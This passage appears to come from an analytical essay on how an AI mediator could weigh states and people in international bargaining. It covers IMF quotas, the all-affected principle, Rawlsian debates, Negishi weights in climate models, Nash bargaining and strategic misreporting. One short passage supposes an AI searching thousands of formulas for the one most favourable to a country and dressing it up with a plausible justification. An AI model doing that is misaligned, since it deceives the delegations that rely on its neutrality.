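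Another principle links voice to "responsibilities", including effective support for the IMF, and the preamble mentions that voluntary contributions help to finance the Fund. This wording could support an argument that countries which lend the IMF extra money should have more votes. BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors rejected that idea in a joint statement on 10 September 2026. According to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026), they said that voluntary contributions should not affect quotas, representation or votes. They also wanted a new formula to protect the poorest members' shares. Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026) quotes their main argument, that the share of emerging and developing economies "in global output and growth" is rising. They therefore accept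 output as a basis for votes but object to counting extra loans. In July 2025 the group had already proposed a formula based on GDP, purchasing power parity and the relative value of currencies, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World reported.

*G 24 2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026) welcomes the Diriyah principles and calls for progress on the 17th review. In October the G-24 asked for quotas that better reflect members' relative weight in the world economy while preserving the representation of emerging and developing countries and the poorest countries, according to allAfrica's *Les pays en développement réclament un financement plus adapté aux défis mondiaux* (2026). That protection is broader than the one in the Diriyah principles, which promise to protect only the shares of the poorest.

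The difference matters because shares have to add up to 100%. If China gained its 8.2 points and no developing country lost any, the full 8.2 would have to come from advanced economies. The United States could give up only about 1.6 points before losing its veto, so Europe, Japan and the other rich members would have to provide the other 6.6. If the promise covers only the poorest countries, part of China's gain could come from countries such as Brazil and Argentina.

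### What an AI could take from this

IMF members have agreed for eight decades that a formula should guide the weights, but they still disagree about what goes into it. An AI can't end this disagreement by calculating more accurately. China's share of the votes is 6.08% today, but it would be 5.56% if basic votes made up 14.3% of the total and 13.84% under the 2008 formula, and each figure is correct under its own rule. An AI could also search thousands of formulas for the one that most favours a particular country and write a plausible justification for it, so delegations would have good reason to distrust a formula that another delegation proposed after calculating the results.

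Current IMF shares reflect old bargains and a veto as well as present output, so they would not give an AI mediator a neutral measure of economic weight, even though nearly every state belongs to the IMF. If states want a mediator to consider economic weight, they should at least tell it which measure to use and how often to update the figures, because the IMF's experience suggests that countries that benefit from old figures will resist new ones.

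They should also decide what the weight is for. The IMF uses one number for contributions, borrowing and votes, and Colodenco and colleagues suggest that members consider separating these roles. A mediator could easily separate them. Suppose state A in the river example offered to pay for the high dam. It could reasonably ask for more influence over the budget and the choice of builders, and the mediator would have to take the request seriously because A could withdraw the money. But paying for the dam would not make A's interest count for more when the mediator judges whether 2 million people in B should lose their land.

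## Should the AI look past governments to the people affected?

Whether each state gets one vote or votes are weighted by population or economic size, governments cast them. An AI mediator could instead start with the people an agreement would help or harm, and treat a government's position as one piece of evidence about what those people need. It would first have to decide which people to count.

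### Who counts as affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to the Roman law code of Justinian, which held that what touches all similarly must have the approval of all. In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He also repeated a half-serious remark by a friend in Latin America that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to his country.

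Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, pointed out that the all-affected principle is circular: who is affected depends on what the decision is, and the decision depends on who takes part in it. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives a simple case with two options, where the first would affect only A and the second only B. If only those affected by the actual decision have the right to take part, then A alone should have decided if the first option wins, and B alone if the second does, so nobody can know which of them to include until the decision has been made.

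Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But people can also be affected by which options are considered, since the money for a canal could have paid for a hospital somewhere else. He concluded that, in principle, the world should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere". The only limit he found convincing was to include only people whom a decision would probably affect, which still leaves a very large electorate. According to *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2016), Goodin offered two substitutes that were more practical: a limited world government that would hear appeals from people harmed by states in which they have no vote, and international law that would make those states compensate them.

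Lagerspetz objects that people liked the principle because they expected it to show where one group's decisions should end and another's begin, but on Goodin's reading it draws no boundaries. Others have tried to shrink the group again. Koenig-Archibugi observes that early decisions narrow later ones. He studied a child labour project in Uttar Pradesh, India, that the International Labour Organization had designed with the Indian government and donors. Once a design like that is fixed, the choices left to a village can affect only a fairly small group, whose members a researcher can identify. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take.

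This circularity is less of a problem for a mediator than for someone designing an electorate, because a mediator can weigh people's interests without giving them votes. Its mandate also limits the options. A mediator that two states have asked to divide a river can't build hospitals on another continent, so it can ignore the patients they would treat. But the mediator writes the drafts itself, and if it counts only the people those drafts affect, it will overlook those who would have gained from a draft it never wrote. It would do better to list everyone who depends on the river before it starts drafting.

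Goodin thought including too many people did no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that such people often vote on prejudice, or on a wish to control how others live. Even if they did vote at random, their votes wouldn't fully cancel. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people and a million others vote by tossing coins. The random votes will typically leave a margin of several hundred. If the 1,000 are unanimous, they get their way about 84% of the time, and if they split 600 to 400, their majority wins only about 58% of the time. Adding up gains and losses avoids this, because a person with nothing at stake adds zero.

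### How much each person should count

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should rise in proportion to how much the decision affects them. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, and everybody loses the thing they care about most. If the most affected person's vote on each proposal instead counts for 5 and the others' votes count for 1 each, all three pass by 5 to 2. Weighting votes by stakes gives the same result as adding up everyone's gains and losses, if people vote for what benefits them.

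Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed a different rule, under which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. They worried that proportional votes would favour the rich, who own property in many places and so have a stake in many decisions. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money isn't the same as a strong interest. A billionaire could lose millions on an investment and still have less at stake than a few poor families who would lose a site central to their way of life. This is a good answer only if someone measures the stakes in something other than money, and negotiators usually have figures in money.

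### Peoples or persons

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument against looking past states to individuals. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the rules of their own society behind a veil of ignorance. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he repeated the thought experiment for international rules, but with parties who represent whole peoples. He included only liberal peoples and those he called decent, which aren't liberal but respect human rights and consult their members. Rawls argued that the parties would agree to keep treaties, treat one another as equals and help any people too burdened to sustain decent institutions. Once every people could sustain such institutions, the parties would not agree to keep narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries.

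Rawls wanted liberal societies to tolerate decent non-liberal ones, and he thought rules built on the liberal idea of free and equal individuals would be intolerant of them. He also held peoples responsible for their choices. In one example, two countries start with the same wealth and population. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls found it unacceptable to tax it to benefit the second. Beitz (2000) writes in *Rawls's Law of peoples* that the theory tends to treat societies as moral agents that have their own interests and can bear responsibility over time. Beitz disagrees with the theory but considers it a powerful challenge.

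Charles Beitz had argued since the 1970s that Rawls's domestic principles should apply to everyone in the world. He reasoned that no one deserves to be born above an oil field, and that trade and investment already tie countries into one economy whose rules make some people richer and others poorer. Thomas Pogge, in *The Incoherence between Rawls’s Theories of Justice*, asks why Rawls counts only the interests of individuals inside a country but gives them no weight between countries. He finds the argument from toleration weak, because on Rawls's own description both liberal and decent societies care about the well-being of their members. International rules that gave some weight to that well-being would offend neither.

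Pogge accepts that a self-governing people should bear more of the burden of its decisions than outsiders do, but not that it should always bear all of it. Some of the people who bear it were never consulted, such as later generations and those at the bottom of a hierarchical society. Luck also affects how a decision turns out. International rules determine how much harm a mistake does, just as a law allowing debt bondage would make a parent's bad loan far worse for the children. The philosopher Stephen Macedo defends Rawls by stressing the moral value of self-government. Pogge replies that families govern themselves too, and nobody thinks that bankruptcy law or public schools have destroyed their autonomy.

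Suppose a country has pumped its wells dry and asks its neighbours for more water from a shared river. A mediator who followed Rawls would make sure the country had enough water to keep functioning and leave it to bear the rest of the loss. One who followed Pogge would ask who had allowed the pumping. If officials sold the pumping permits to their friends, it seems unfair for villagers who had no say to go thirsty. But if the neighbours make up the whole loss, those who saved water will have to give it to those who wasted it, and the next government will have less reason to be careful. Pogge's compromise, in which the country bears a large share of the loss but not all of it, seems the most sensible, though it doesn't specify how large that share should be.

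Wellman suggests in *Reinterpreting Rawls's the law of peoples* that many commentators may have misunderstood Rawls's aim. Rawls described *The Law of Peoples* as an account of the foreign policy of a just liberal people. If that is right, he was asking how a country should behave when it acts for itself. A mediator acts for neither side, so Rawls's reasons for dealing respectfully with other peoples don't show that it should disregard individuals when judging whether terms are fair.

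### When a government doesn't speak for its people

In Rawls's theory, the parties represent peoples, but the delegations at real talks represent governments. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, objects that the populations of states aren't "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that the theory therefore has nothing to offer on conflicts between groups within a state. Such conflicts are common in mediated disputes. A ministry may want a dam for electricity, while a minority in the hills would lose its land, and only the ministry is represented at the talks.

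In Barberà and Jackson's model, a government that ignores public opinion should have a smaller vote. This makes sense in a council, where the vote is the only information available. In a mediation, the same rule could punish people twice, first when their rulers ignore them and again when the mediator discounts their country. The mediator can avoid this by counting individuals directly.

However, an AI that counts individuals directly may come to believe that it knows their interests better than their government does. According to Lagerspetz, a person appointed to speak for future generations may improve a decision, but those generations don't participate in it, because they can't authorise the person who speaks for them. Similarly, the people in the hills didn't choose the AI that estimates what they want, can't dismiss it, and may never learn what it said on their behalf. Its estimate is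 also likely to be least accurate for people who leave few written records, and some language models value lives differently depending on the country.

Governments would also have reason to object. A delegation would find it easier to accept that its figures were wrong than that a foreign company's software understood its citizens better than it did. Its opponents would also be glad to quote the AI against it. If a government stops trusting the mediator, the mediator can't help that government's people, because only the government can sign an agreement.

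An AI mediator can report how a draft would affect people more reliably than it can report what they want. It can show that a draft would flood the land of 2 million people, explain where the number comes from and invite both the delegation and the residents to correct it. It has much less basis for saying that the residents would accept money for their land, unless someone has asked them. Fung and Gray describe an obligation to review how a decision affects people as a weaker form of influence than a vote. They also suggest using the all-affected principle as a tripwire that triggers an investigation whenever a decision harms people who had no influence over it. A mediator could do this without claiming to represent anybody. It could refuse to call a draft fair until the government had explained what would happen to the residents.

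### How climate models add up countries

For decades, economists have used integrated assessment models to add up the interests of the world's regions. They combine a model of the economy with a simple climate model and look for the policy that produces the most well-being over several centuries. One such model, William Nordhaus's RICE, divides the world into 12 regions. Cutting emissions costs each region money now and reduces the damage that warming does to all of them later.

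The models assume that an extra dollar helps a person less the more they already have. Maximizing the sum of everyone's well-being therefore means moving money from rich regions to poor ones until their incomes are equal, and the climate hardly features in the result. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes modellers who admitted that such transfers would greatly improve social welfare but wanted to prevent them, because otherwise climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

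They did it with welfare weights, which are multipliers on each region's well-being. The method comes from the economist Takashi Negishi. He proved that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility if each person's weight is the inverse of their marginal utility, the well-being they would get from one more dollar. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights in such a sum, whereas Negishi's method sets them according to what people already have.

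Suppose, as is common, that well-being is the logarithm of consumption. Someone who consumes c dollars a year then has a marginal utility of 1/c, so their Negishi weight is c.

| | Consumes $60,000 | Consumes $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being from one more dollar | 1/60,000 | 1/3,000 |
| Negishi weight | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Weighted value of the dollar | 1 | 1 |

The richer person's well-being gets 20 times the weight of the poorer person's. A dollar then counts the same whoever has it, so a transfer between them produces no gain in the model. With equal weights on well-being, the poorer person's dollar counts 20 times as much as the richer person's.

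The gap widens if marginal utility falls faster. RICE uses an elasticity of 1.5, so marginal utility is proportional to 1/c^1.5. The same two people would then have weights in a ratio of about 89 to 1.

To find the weights for a climate model, the modeller first runs it with no weights and no transfers between regions. This shows how much each region consumes in each period. The modeller then sets each region's weight to the inverse of its marginal utility in that period and runs the model again.

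### For and against Negishi weights

Stanton mainly objects that these models treat human welfare as more valuable in richer regions. She also finds them inconsistent. They apply the principle of diminishing returns over time, counting a dollar of damage to future generations for less than a dollar of cost today because they assume those generations will be richer. But they cancel out the same principle when they compare rich and poor regions within one period. Both choices tend to weaken climate policy, because the damage falls largely on the future and on poor countries.

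She worries most that few users know about any of this. Model descriptions refer to equalising "the shadow price of capital", and policymakers who read that a policy is "optimal" may take the result as "impartial truth". Her proposed remedies include publishing results with and without the weights. An AI mediator that quoted such a model's "optimal" carbon price would make the same mistake, even if no developer had chosen to favour rich countries.

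Defenders of Negishi weights reply that the weights are a convenient way to calculate what markets would do, and that nobody should read them as a judgement about whose life matters more. Nordhaus has written that if the existing distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic". Defenders add that modellers considered large transfers politically unrealistic, and that the weights produce a single carbon price for the whole world, which cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. Governments that care about inequality could in theory redistribute the gains separately.

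The first reply is fair for forecasts, but anyone who relies on it can no longer claim that the result is what countries ought to do. In *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, Lang (2026) answers the argument about political realism by arguing that if large transfers are impossible, the modeller can rule them out as a constraint and still give everyone's well-being equal weight. Lang also doubts that governments can settle climate policy first and inequality later, since people's willingness to pay for lower emissions depends on how rich they are.

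Lang's distinction between weights and constraints also matters for a mediator. If the mediator knows that a rich state will never sign a draft, it should report that the draft is unlikely to succeed, but not rate it as less fair for that reason.

### What different weights do to a carbon price

Lang tested how much the weights matter by running the 2010 version of RICE three times with no transfers between regions. One run used Negishi weights. The other two gave everyone's well-being in a given period equal weight, but one kept a single world carbon price and the other let each region have its own. Prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the last column compares total industrial emissions from 2005 to 2595.

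| Weights | Carbon price in 2025 | Peak warming | Emissions compared with Negishi weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi | $25 | 3.00°C | |
| Equal, one world price | $29 | 2.93°C | about 5% lower |
| Equal, regional prices | $5 to $338 | 2.60°C | 21% lower |

In the third run, the price is $338 in the United States, $199 in the European Union, $32 in China, $10 in India and $5 in Africa. The model sets each region's price so that cutting one more tonne would reduce well-being by the same amount everywhere. Africa's Negishi weight is roughly 70 times smaller than that of the United States, so a dollar adds about 70 times as much well-being in Africa. The two regions' prices differ by nearly the same factor.

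Poor regions emit more in this run than under Negishi weights, but rich and middle-income regions cut their emissions by more than that increase. The rich regions lose overall, although every region consumes more after 2150 because climate damage is lower. A mediator who proposed these prices would be asking today's American voters to pay for benefits that reach their country more than a century later.

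Lang also calculated the world price each region would choose if only its own welfare counted. Africa would choose $64, the European Union $63, the United States $30, China $13 and Russia $7. Russia's choice would let the world warm by almost 4°C. In a model with two regions, Lang proved that equal weights lead to a higher world price than Negishi weights only if the poorer region would choose a higher price than the richer one. Giving more weight to the poor therefore doesn't always mean a stricter climate policy. It does in RICE because Africa has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang gave Africa the same damage function as the United States, peak warming under equal weights and a single price went back to 3.00°C.

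In slides for a January 2026 workshop, Lang connects these weights to voting. If each extra tonne does constant damage and larger economies can cut proportionally more at the same price, the Negishi price is the average of the regions' preferred prices, weighted by the size of their economies. With logarithmic utility, the price under equal weights is approximately the average weighted by population. Lang calls the first "one dollar, one vote" and the second "one person, one vote". Modellers who use Negishi weights are therefore choosing something close to the IMF's way of counting, though they may not realise it. For example, a rich region of 1 billion people who consume $60,000 each might want a price of $30, while a poor region of 3 billion who consume $3,000 each might want $64. The average is about $34 when weighted by the size of the economies and $55.50 when weighted by population.

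All these results come from one model, which leaves out inequality within its 12 regions and uncertainty about the future. They also depend on how much weight future people get. The runs above discount well-being by 1.5% a year, so the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as that of someone alive today. At a rate of 0.1%, the price rises from $25 to about $100 under Negishi weights, and from $29 to $121 under equal weights with a single price. The discount rate affects the single price much more than the national weights do, so a mediator should not accept a standard rate without discussion.

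### Who has the right to pollute

*Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) offers an alternative to both Negishi's weights and equal weights, arguing that the correct weights depend on who has which rights. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who studied how people bargain over harm such as smoke or noise once the law has settled who may do what.

Suppose factories in one country pollute a river and cause $100 million of damage in the country downstream, and cleaning the water would cost $40 million. Cleaning is worthwhile whoever pays. If the upstream country has a right to pollute, the downstream country has to pay the $40 million to avoid the damage. If the downstream country has a right to clean water, the upstream country has to pay. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, but the downstream country is $40 million better off under the second.

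Lang and colleagues show that the two systems of rights correspond to different sets of welfare weights, which they call "beneficiary pays" and "polluter pays" weights. Negishi weights correspond to a mixture of the two systems in which countries don't pay one another. Modellers had used Negishi weights to keep climate change separate from global inequality, but Lang and colleagues point out that this doesn't single out one Pareto-optimal outcome, because climate change and climate policy themselves redistribute wealth. Under the other two sets of weights, countries do pay one another. These payments give a theoretical basis for emissions-cutting finance and for loss and damage compensation, both of which governments already argue about at climate talks.

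This approach could help a mediator, because diplomats are more used to arguing about rights than about how much a foreigner's welfare counts. But it doesn't settle the argument, since a country with large emissions and little damage has an obvious reason to prefer a right to pollute. A mediator that adopts any of the three sets of weights also takes a side on a legal question the states may not have asked it to answer.

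Each delegation will also bring its own estimate of the harm, which already reflects how much weight it gives to foreigners. In *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, Anthoff and Tol (2007) take the position of a single government. They object that earlier equity weights, which count a dollar for more when a poor person loses it, don't value harm at home as the country itself would. For example, if the weights count a dollar lost by someone who consumes $12,000 as exactly one dollar, then with logarithmic utility a dollar lost by someone who consumes $60,000 counts as only 20 cents. A rich country's finance ministry would hardly accept that figure for damage to its own citizens.

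Anthoff and Tol propose four ways for a government to count climate damage abroad: sovereignty, altruism, good neighbour and compensation. They differ in how much the government cares about people abroad and how far it accepts liability for harming them, and they produce radically different estimates of the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. A government that counts only damage in its own territory can leave out a flood in another country, while one that accepts a duty to compensate has to include what it would owe the victims. If two delegations present very different damage figures, the mediator should check whose losses each figure includes before looking for an error in the climate science.

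## Can the AI avoid choosing weights by seeking a bargain?

A mediator that can't defend any set of weights could look for the deal that two rational, well-informed states would reach on their own. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash worked out what that deal should be, and he included trade between two nations among his examples. His method doesn't require measuring both states' gains on a common scale, but it does require knowing each state's disagreement point, which is how well it would do without a deal.

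### The largest product of gains

Suppose an upstream state and a downstream state share a river that could supply 100 units of water a year if they built a dam together. Without an agreement, the upstream state gets 40 units, the downstream state gets 10, and the rest runs into the sea. Assume for now that every unit is worth the same to the state that receives it. Nash's solution is the division with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

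(x − 40) × (y − 10)

Here x and y are the upstream and downstream states' shares, which add up to 100. Splitting the river evenly gives a product of 10 × 40 = 400, and a 60–40 split gives 20 × 30 = 600. The product is largest at 65 and 35, where each state gains 25 units and the product is 25 × 25 = 625.

Nash derived the formula from four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: no other available deal is better for both sides.
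- Symmetry: if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one side's utility in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen deal is still available, it remains the choice. (One of Arrow's conditions has the same name, but it concerns how parties rank pairs of options.)

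To prove this, he takes the deal with the largest product of gains and chooses units in which each side gains 1 from it. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some gamble between such a deal and the first one would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. He then adds imaginary deals until the set is symmetrical, still with no total above 2. In this larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only the deal that gives each side 1. By independence, that deal is still the solution when the imaginary deals are removed.

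In Nash's example, two men, Bill and Jack, barter without money. In the best trade, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the figures Nash made up, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If Jack multiplied all his figures by ten, the same trade would have the largest product of gains, so nobody has to decide whether Bill's 12 is really more than Jack's 5.

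### The weights inside the product

The bargain still implies weights, however. Bill and Jack's trade also has the highest weighted sum of gains if each man's weight is 1 divided by his gain from the trade, which is 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. Multiplying Jack's figures by ten would cut his weight to 1/50 and leave the result unchanged. The bargain determines these weights, much as people's existing consumption determines Negishi weights, and nobody has argued that Bill and Jack deserve them.

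The symmetry axiom also involves a choice. Nash justified it by assuming that the two bargainers are equally skilled, which is easy to accept for Bill and Jack. Between countries, it treats each delegation as one bargainer, however many people it represents. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, described all the solutions that satisfy Nash's axioms except symmetry. They maximise a product in which the gains have exponents:

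(x − 40)^a × (y − 10)^b

The exponents a and b act as weights. Kalai also proved that these weighted solutions are exactly the ones that result from copying the two bargainers and applying Nash's ordinary rule to the larger group. If the upstream state has 3 million people and the downstream state has 1 million, a mediator could treat each million as one bargainer, so a is 3 and b is 1. The upstream state then gets three quarters of the 50 units at stake, which makes the overall division 77.5 to 22.5.

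Under this rule, every million people gain 12.5 units. Under the symmetrical rule, the million people downstream gain 25 units, and each million upstream gain about 8.3. The mediator therefore still has to choose between treating states equally and treating people equally. If A and E from the earlier river example were the only parties, population weights would give A 97% of the gains.

Leaving out interpersonal comparison also prevents the mediator from taking account of need. Suppose the downstream state is so short of water that its first extra units matter far more to it than later ones, and its benefit rises with the square root of the extra water. The symmetrical solution then maximises (x − 40) × √(y − 10), so the upstream state's share rises from 65 units to about 73.3 and the downstream state's falls from 35 to about 26.7. The downstream state gets less because its need is more urgent.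 This probably describes how desperate parties fare in negotiations, but few people would consider their desperation a reason to give them less.

### Another solution to the same bargain

In the simple case where every unit is worth the same, the upstream state's canals might be able to carry only 60 units. Nash's split of 65 and 35 would then be impossible, and the product would be largest at 60 and 40.

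Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different axioms that lead to a different answer. Under their solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below its disagreement point. The upstream state could gain at most 20 units, because of its canals. The downstream state could gain at most 50, by leaving the upstream state with 40. Giving each state five sevenths of its maximum gain uses up all the water. The upstream state gains about 14.3 units, for a total of about 54.3, and the downstream state gains about 35.7, for a total of about 45.7.

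If the canals had no limit, both states could gain up to 50, and both solutions would be 65 and 35. The solutions can differ when a limit removes options that nobody was going to choose. Suppose the canals could carry only 70 units. A division of 65 and 35 would still be possible, so Nash's solution would stay the same under his axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would change to about 58.8 and 41.3, because the upstream state's best possible gain would fall from 50 to 30.

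Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with monotonicity, which means that a state should not lose when the available deals become more favourable to it. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose two states can gain 100 and 0, 75 and 75, or 0 and 100, or any mixture of these. Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's both give each state 75. An engineer then finds a design that would give the upstream state 100 and the downstream state 70. Whatever the upstream state gains, the downstream state can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. But Nash's solution selects the new design, because it has the largest product of gains (7,000, against 5,625 for the old deal), so the downstream state's gain falls from 75 to 70. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both states' gains rise to about 76.9.

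Both axioms sound reasonable, but no solution can satisfy both along with Nash's other three. In the case of the 60-unit canals, the choice between them makes a difference of 5.7 units of water, and a delegation is likely to favor whichever axiom gives it more.

### AI agents that disagree about fairness

Similar disagreements can prevent a deal between AI agents even if they all want to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players repeatedly choose between B and S, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. A player who wants the highest total prefers B, and one who cares most about the worse-off player prefers S. Nash's product is highest if they toss a coin between the two, which gives them 3 and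 1.5 on average.

The researchers trained agents separately, some to maximise the total payoff and others to follow a rule that also penalised inequality, and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that had not trained together usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs with the same rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs with different rules did much worse. In a game where agents collected coins on a grid, some mistook their partner's attempt at a more equal division for cheating and punished it.

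Coordination improved when Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a list of acceptable rules and let them switch if they detected that their partner was following another one. It then failed only if the two lists had no rule in common. But when an agent that accepted both rules was paired with one that accepted only the rule against inequality, the flexible agent followed its partner's rule. The agents were small programs with exact information about each other's payoffs, so the results may not carry over to language models. The incentive to be inflexible is familiar in diplomacy, though. If two states send AI negotiators to the same mediator, the state whose AI accepts only one idea of fairness has an advantage. A mediator can reduce this advantage by getting both sides to accept a rule before anyone knows which side it favours.

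A mediator may also need only to rule out bad deals. Stastny and colleagues compare a deal that gives two players 15 and 10 with one that gives them 1 and 11. Neither deal is better for both players, but no impartial rule would favour the second, because it has a lower total, more inequality and a worse result for whoever gets least. A mediator could discard deals like the second without deciding which impartial rule is right.

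### Bargaining with a threat

Nash's 1950 theory assumes that neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. This assumption fails on most rivers, since the upstream state can close its gates. Nash extended the theory to cover threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953).

Suppose the upstream state threatens to seize a disputed reservoir, which would raise what it gets without a deal from 40 units to 60. The downstream state would still get 10. Only 30 units remain to share, 15 each, and Nash's solution becomes 75 and 25. The upstream state has gained 10 units without moving a soldier. In general, if d1 and d2 are what the upstream and downstream states would get without a deal, the upstream state's share is

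(100 + d1 − d2) / 2

Only the difference between d1 and d2 matters, so a threat can raise a state's share even if carrying it out would hurt that state. If the upstream state threatens to close its gates, which would leave it with 35 units and its neighbour with none, its share rises from 65 to 67.5. The neighbour has to believe the threat. Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's single encounter. Neighbours on a river deal with each other indefinitely, so their situation is closer to a repeated game.

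A defender of Nash's solution can reply that a mediator has to work with power as it is. A deal must leave each state at least as well off as it would be with no deal. Otherwise the state won't sign, or will leave later if it signs by mistake. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that this requirement can replace Pareto optimality among Nash's axioms without changing the solution.

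However, this requirement only sets the least that each state must get. It doesn't oblige the mediator to divide the gains from that starting point. If the upstream state could get 60 units by seizing the reservoir, it would still do better under the original division of 65 and 35. The mediator can therefore disregard the threat and recommend that division, which both states have reason to sign. If the seizure would bring in 70 units, the mediator has to offer the upstream state at least 70. But it can stop at 70 and 30, instead of measuring gains from 70 and 10 and arriving at 80 and 20. Lang's distinction between weights and constraints applies here too, because the threat limits which deals are possible but doesn't make a larger share fair.

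In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) also separated the status quo from the threat point and let the outcome depend on both. They obtained a class of solutions instead of a single formula, so a mediator who uses their approach has to decide how much the threat should count.

If the mediator discounts threats, the upstream state may hold out for 75 or look for another mediator, and the mediator can't compel it to accept 65. Rewarding threats probably does more damage in the long run, especially if the mediator is an AI with a published formula. Every government could then calculate that an extra unit of d1 adds half a unit to its share of the settlement, and the incentive to seize a reservoir would be strongest shortly before the talks.

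The mediator also has to decide which disagreement points to discount. One that relies on seizing a reservoir is easy to discount, because the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. One that relies on finding another supplier is plainly legitimate. Digging a canal on one's own territory, or cutting off a neighbour's trade, is harder to classify. Even the original 40 and 10 may be the result of a war that is no longer discussed. As with the right to pollute, the mediator can't decide where to start measuring gains without taking some view of who is entitled to what.

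With more than two states, groups can make threats as well. Suppose three states can share 120 units and would each get nothing without a deal. Nash's solution gives them 40 each. But if two of them could get 90 units by making a deal without the third, they could threaten to do so and take 45 each. Ray and Vohra (2024) give axioms under which such a threat constrains the solution but doesn't change the disagreement point, so the two states get 45 each and the third gets 30. If the mediator instead treated 45, 45 and 0 as the disagreement point and split the remaining 30 units equally, the two states would get 55 each and the third only 10.

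### What the states keep secret

Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. Mediator.ai, a website launched in April 2026, tries to discover them. Its maker, who posts as sanity, explains in *Show HN* (2026) on the forum Hacker News that a language model interviews each party about what it wants. Language models are bad at scoring a draft but good at comparing two, so the program estimates each party's utilities from comparisons. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the more promising drafts, then looks for an agreement that everyone is likely to accept.

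sanity got the idea while negotiating a prenuptial agreement, which is a long way from a treaty. The method also depends heavily on the model's guesses, because Nash's formula needs more than a ranking of drafts. It needs to know, for example, whether a party would prefer a certain compromise to an even chance of its best or worst draft.

One commenter on the post predicted that the most demanding person would get the most by pretending to care more about everything. Another replied that scale invariance prevents this. It does if someone multiplies every figure by ten, but it doesn't prevent gains from lying about the disagreement point. If the upstream state would get 40 units without a deal but convinces the mediator that it would get 60, it receives 75 units, just as if the threat to the reservoir were real. If it claims 95, there seems to be nothing left to share, and the talks fail even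 though a deal was possible.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can fully solve this problem. (Satterthwaite had already helped to show that voting rules can reward lies.) Their theorem concerns a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who might pay for it. It applies under these conditions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other.
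- The two values are independent, and each could fall anywhere within a range.
- The ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale is worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about their average gain and not about risk.
- Either can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- No outsider adds money.

In that case, no procedure ensures that the object is sold if and only if the buyer values it more than the seller does. This is because each side can get a better price by misstating its value, and the lie hurts that side only when it prevents a sale.

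Suppose a state could sell its neighbour a water right worth $50 million to the seller and $70 million to the buyer. Neither state would have a reason to lie about the right's value if the buyer paid the seller's value and the seller received the buyer's value, because neither state's report would affect its own price. But the buyer would then pay $50 million and the seller would receive $70 million, so someone else would have to provide the other $20 million.

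If each value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million, the smallest subsidy that would make every worthwhile sale happen averages about $16.7 million, which equals the two states' average combined gain from those sales. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure leads to a sale only when the buyer's value is at least $25 million higher than the seller's. It loses 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the total gain, because the sales it loses are the least valuable.

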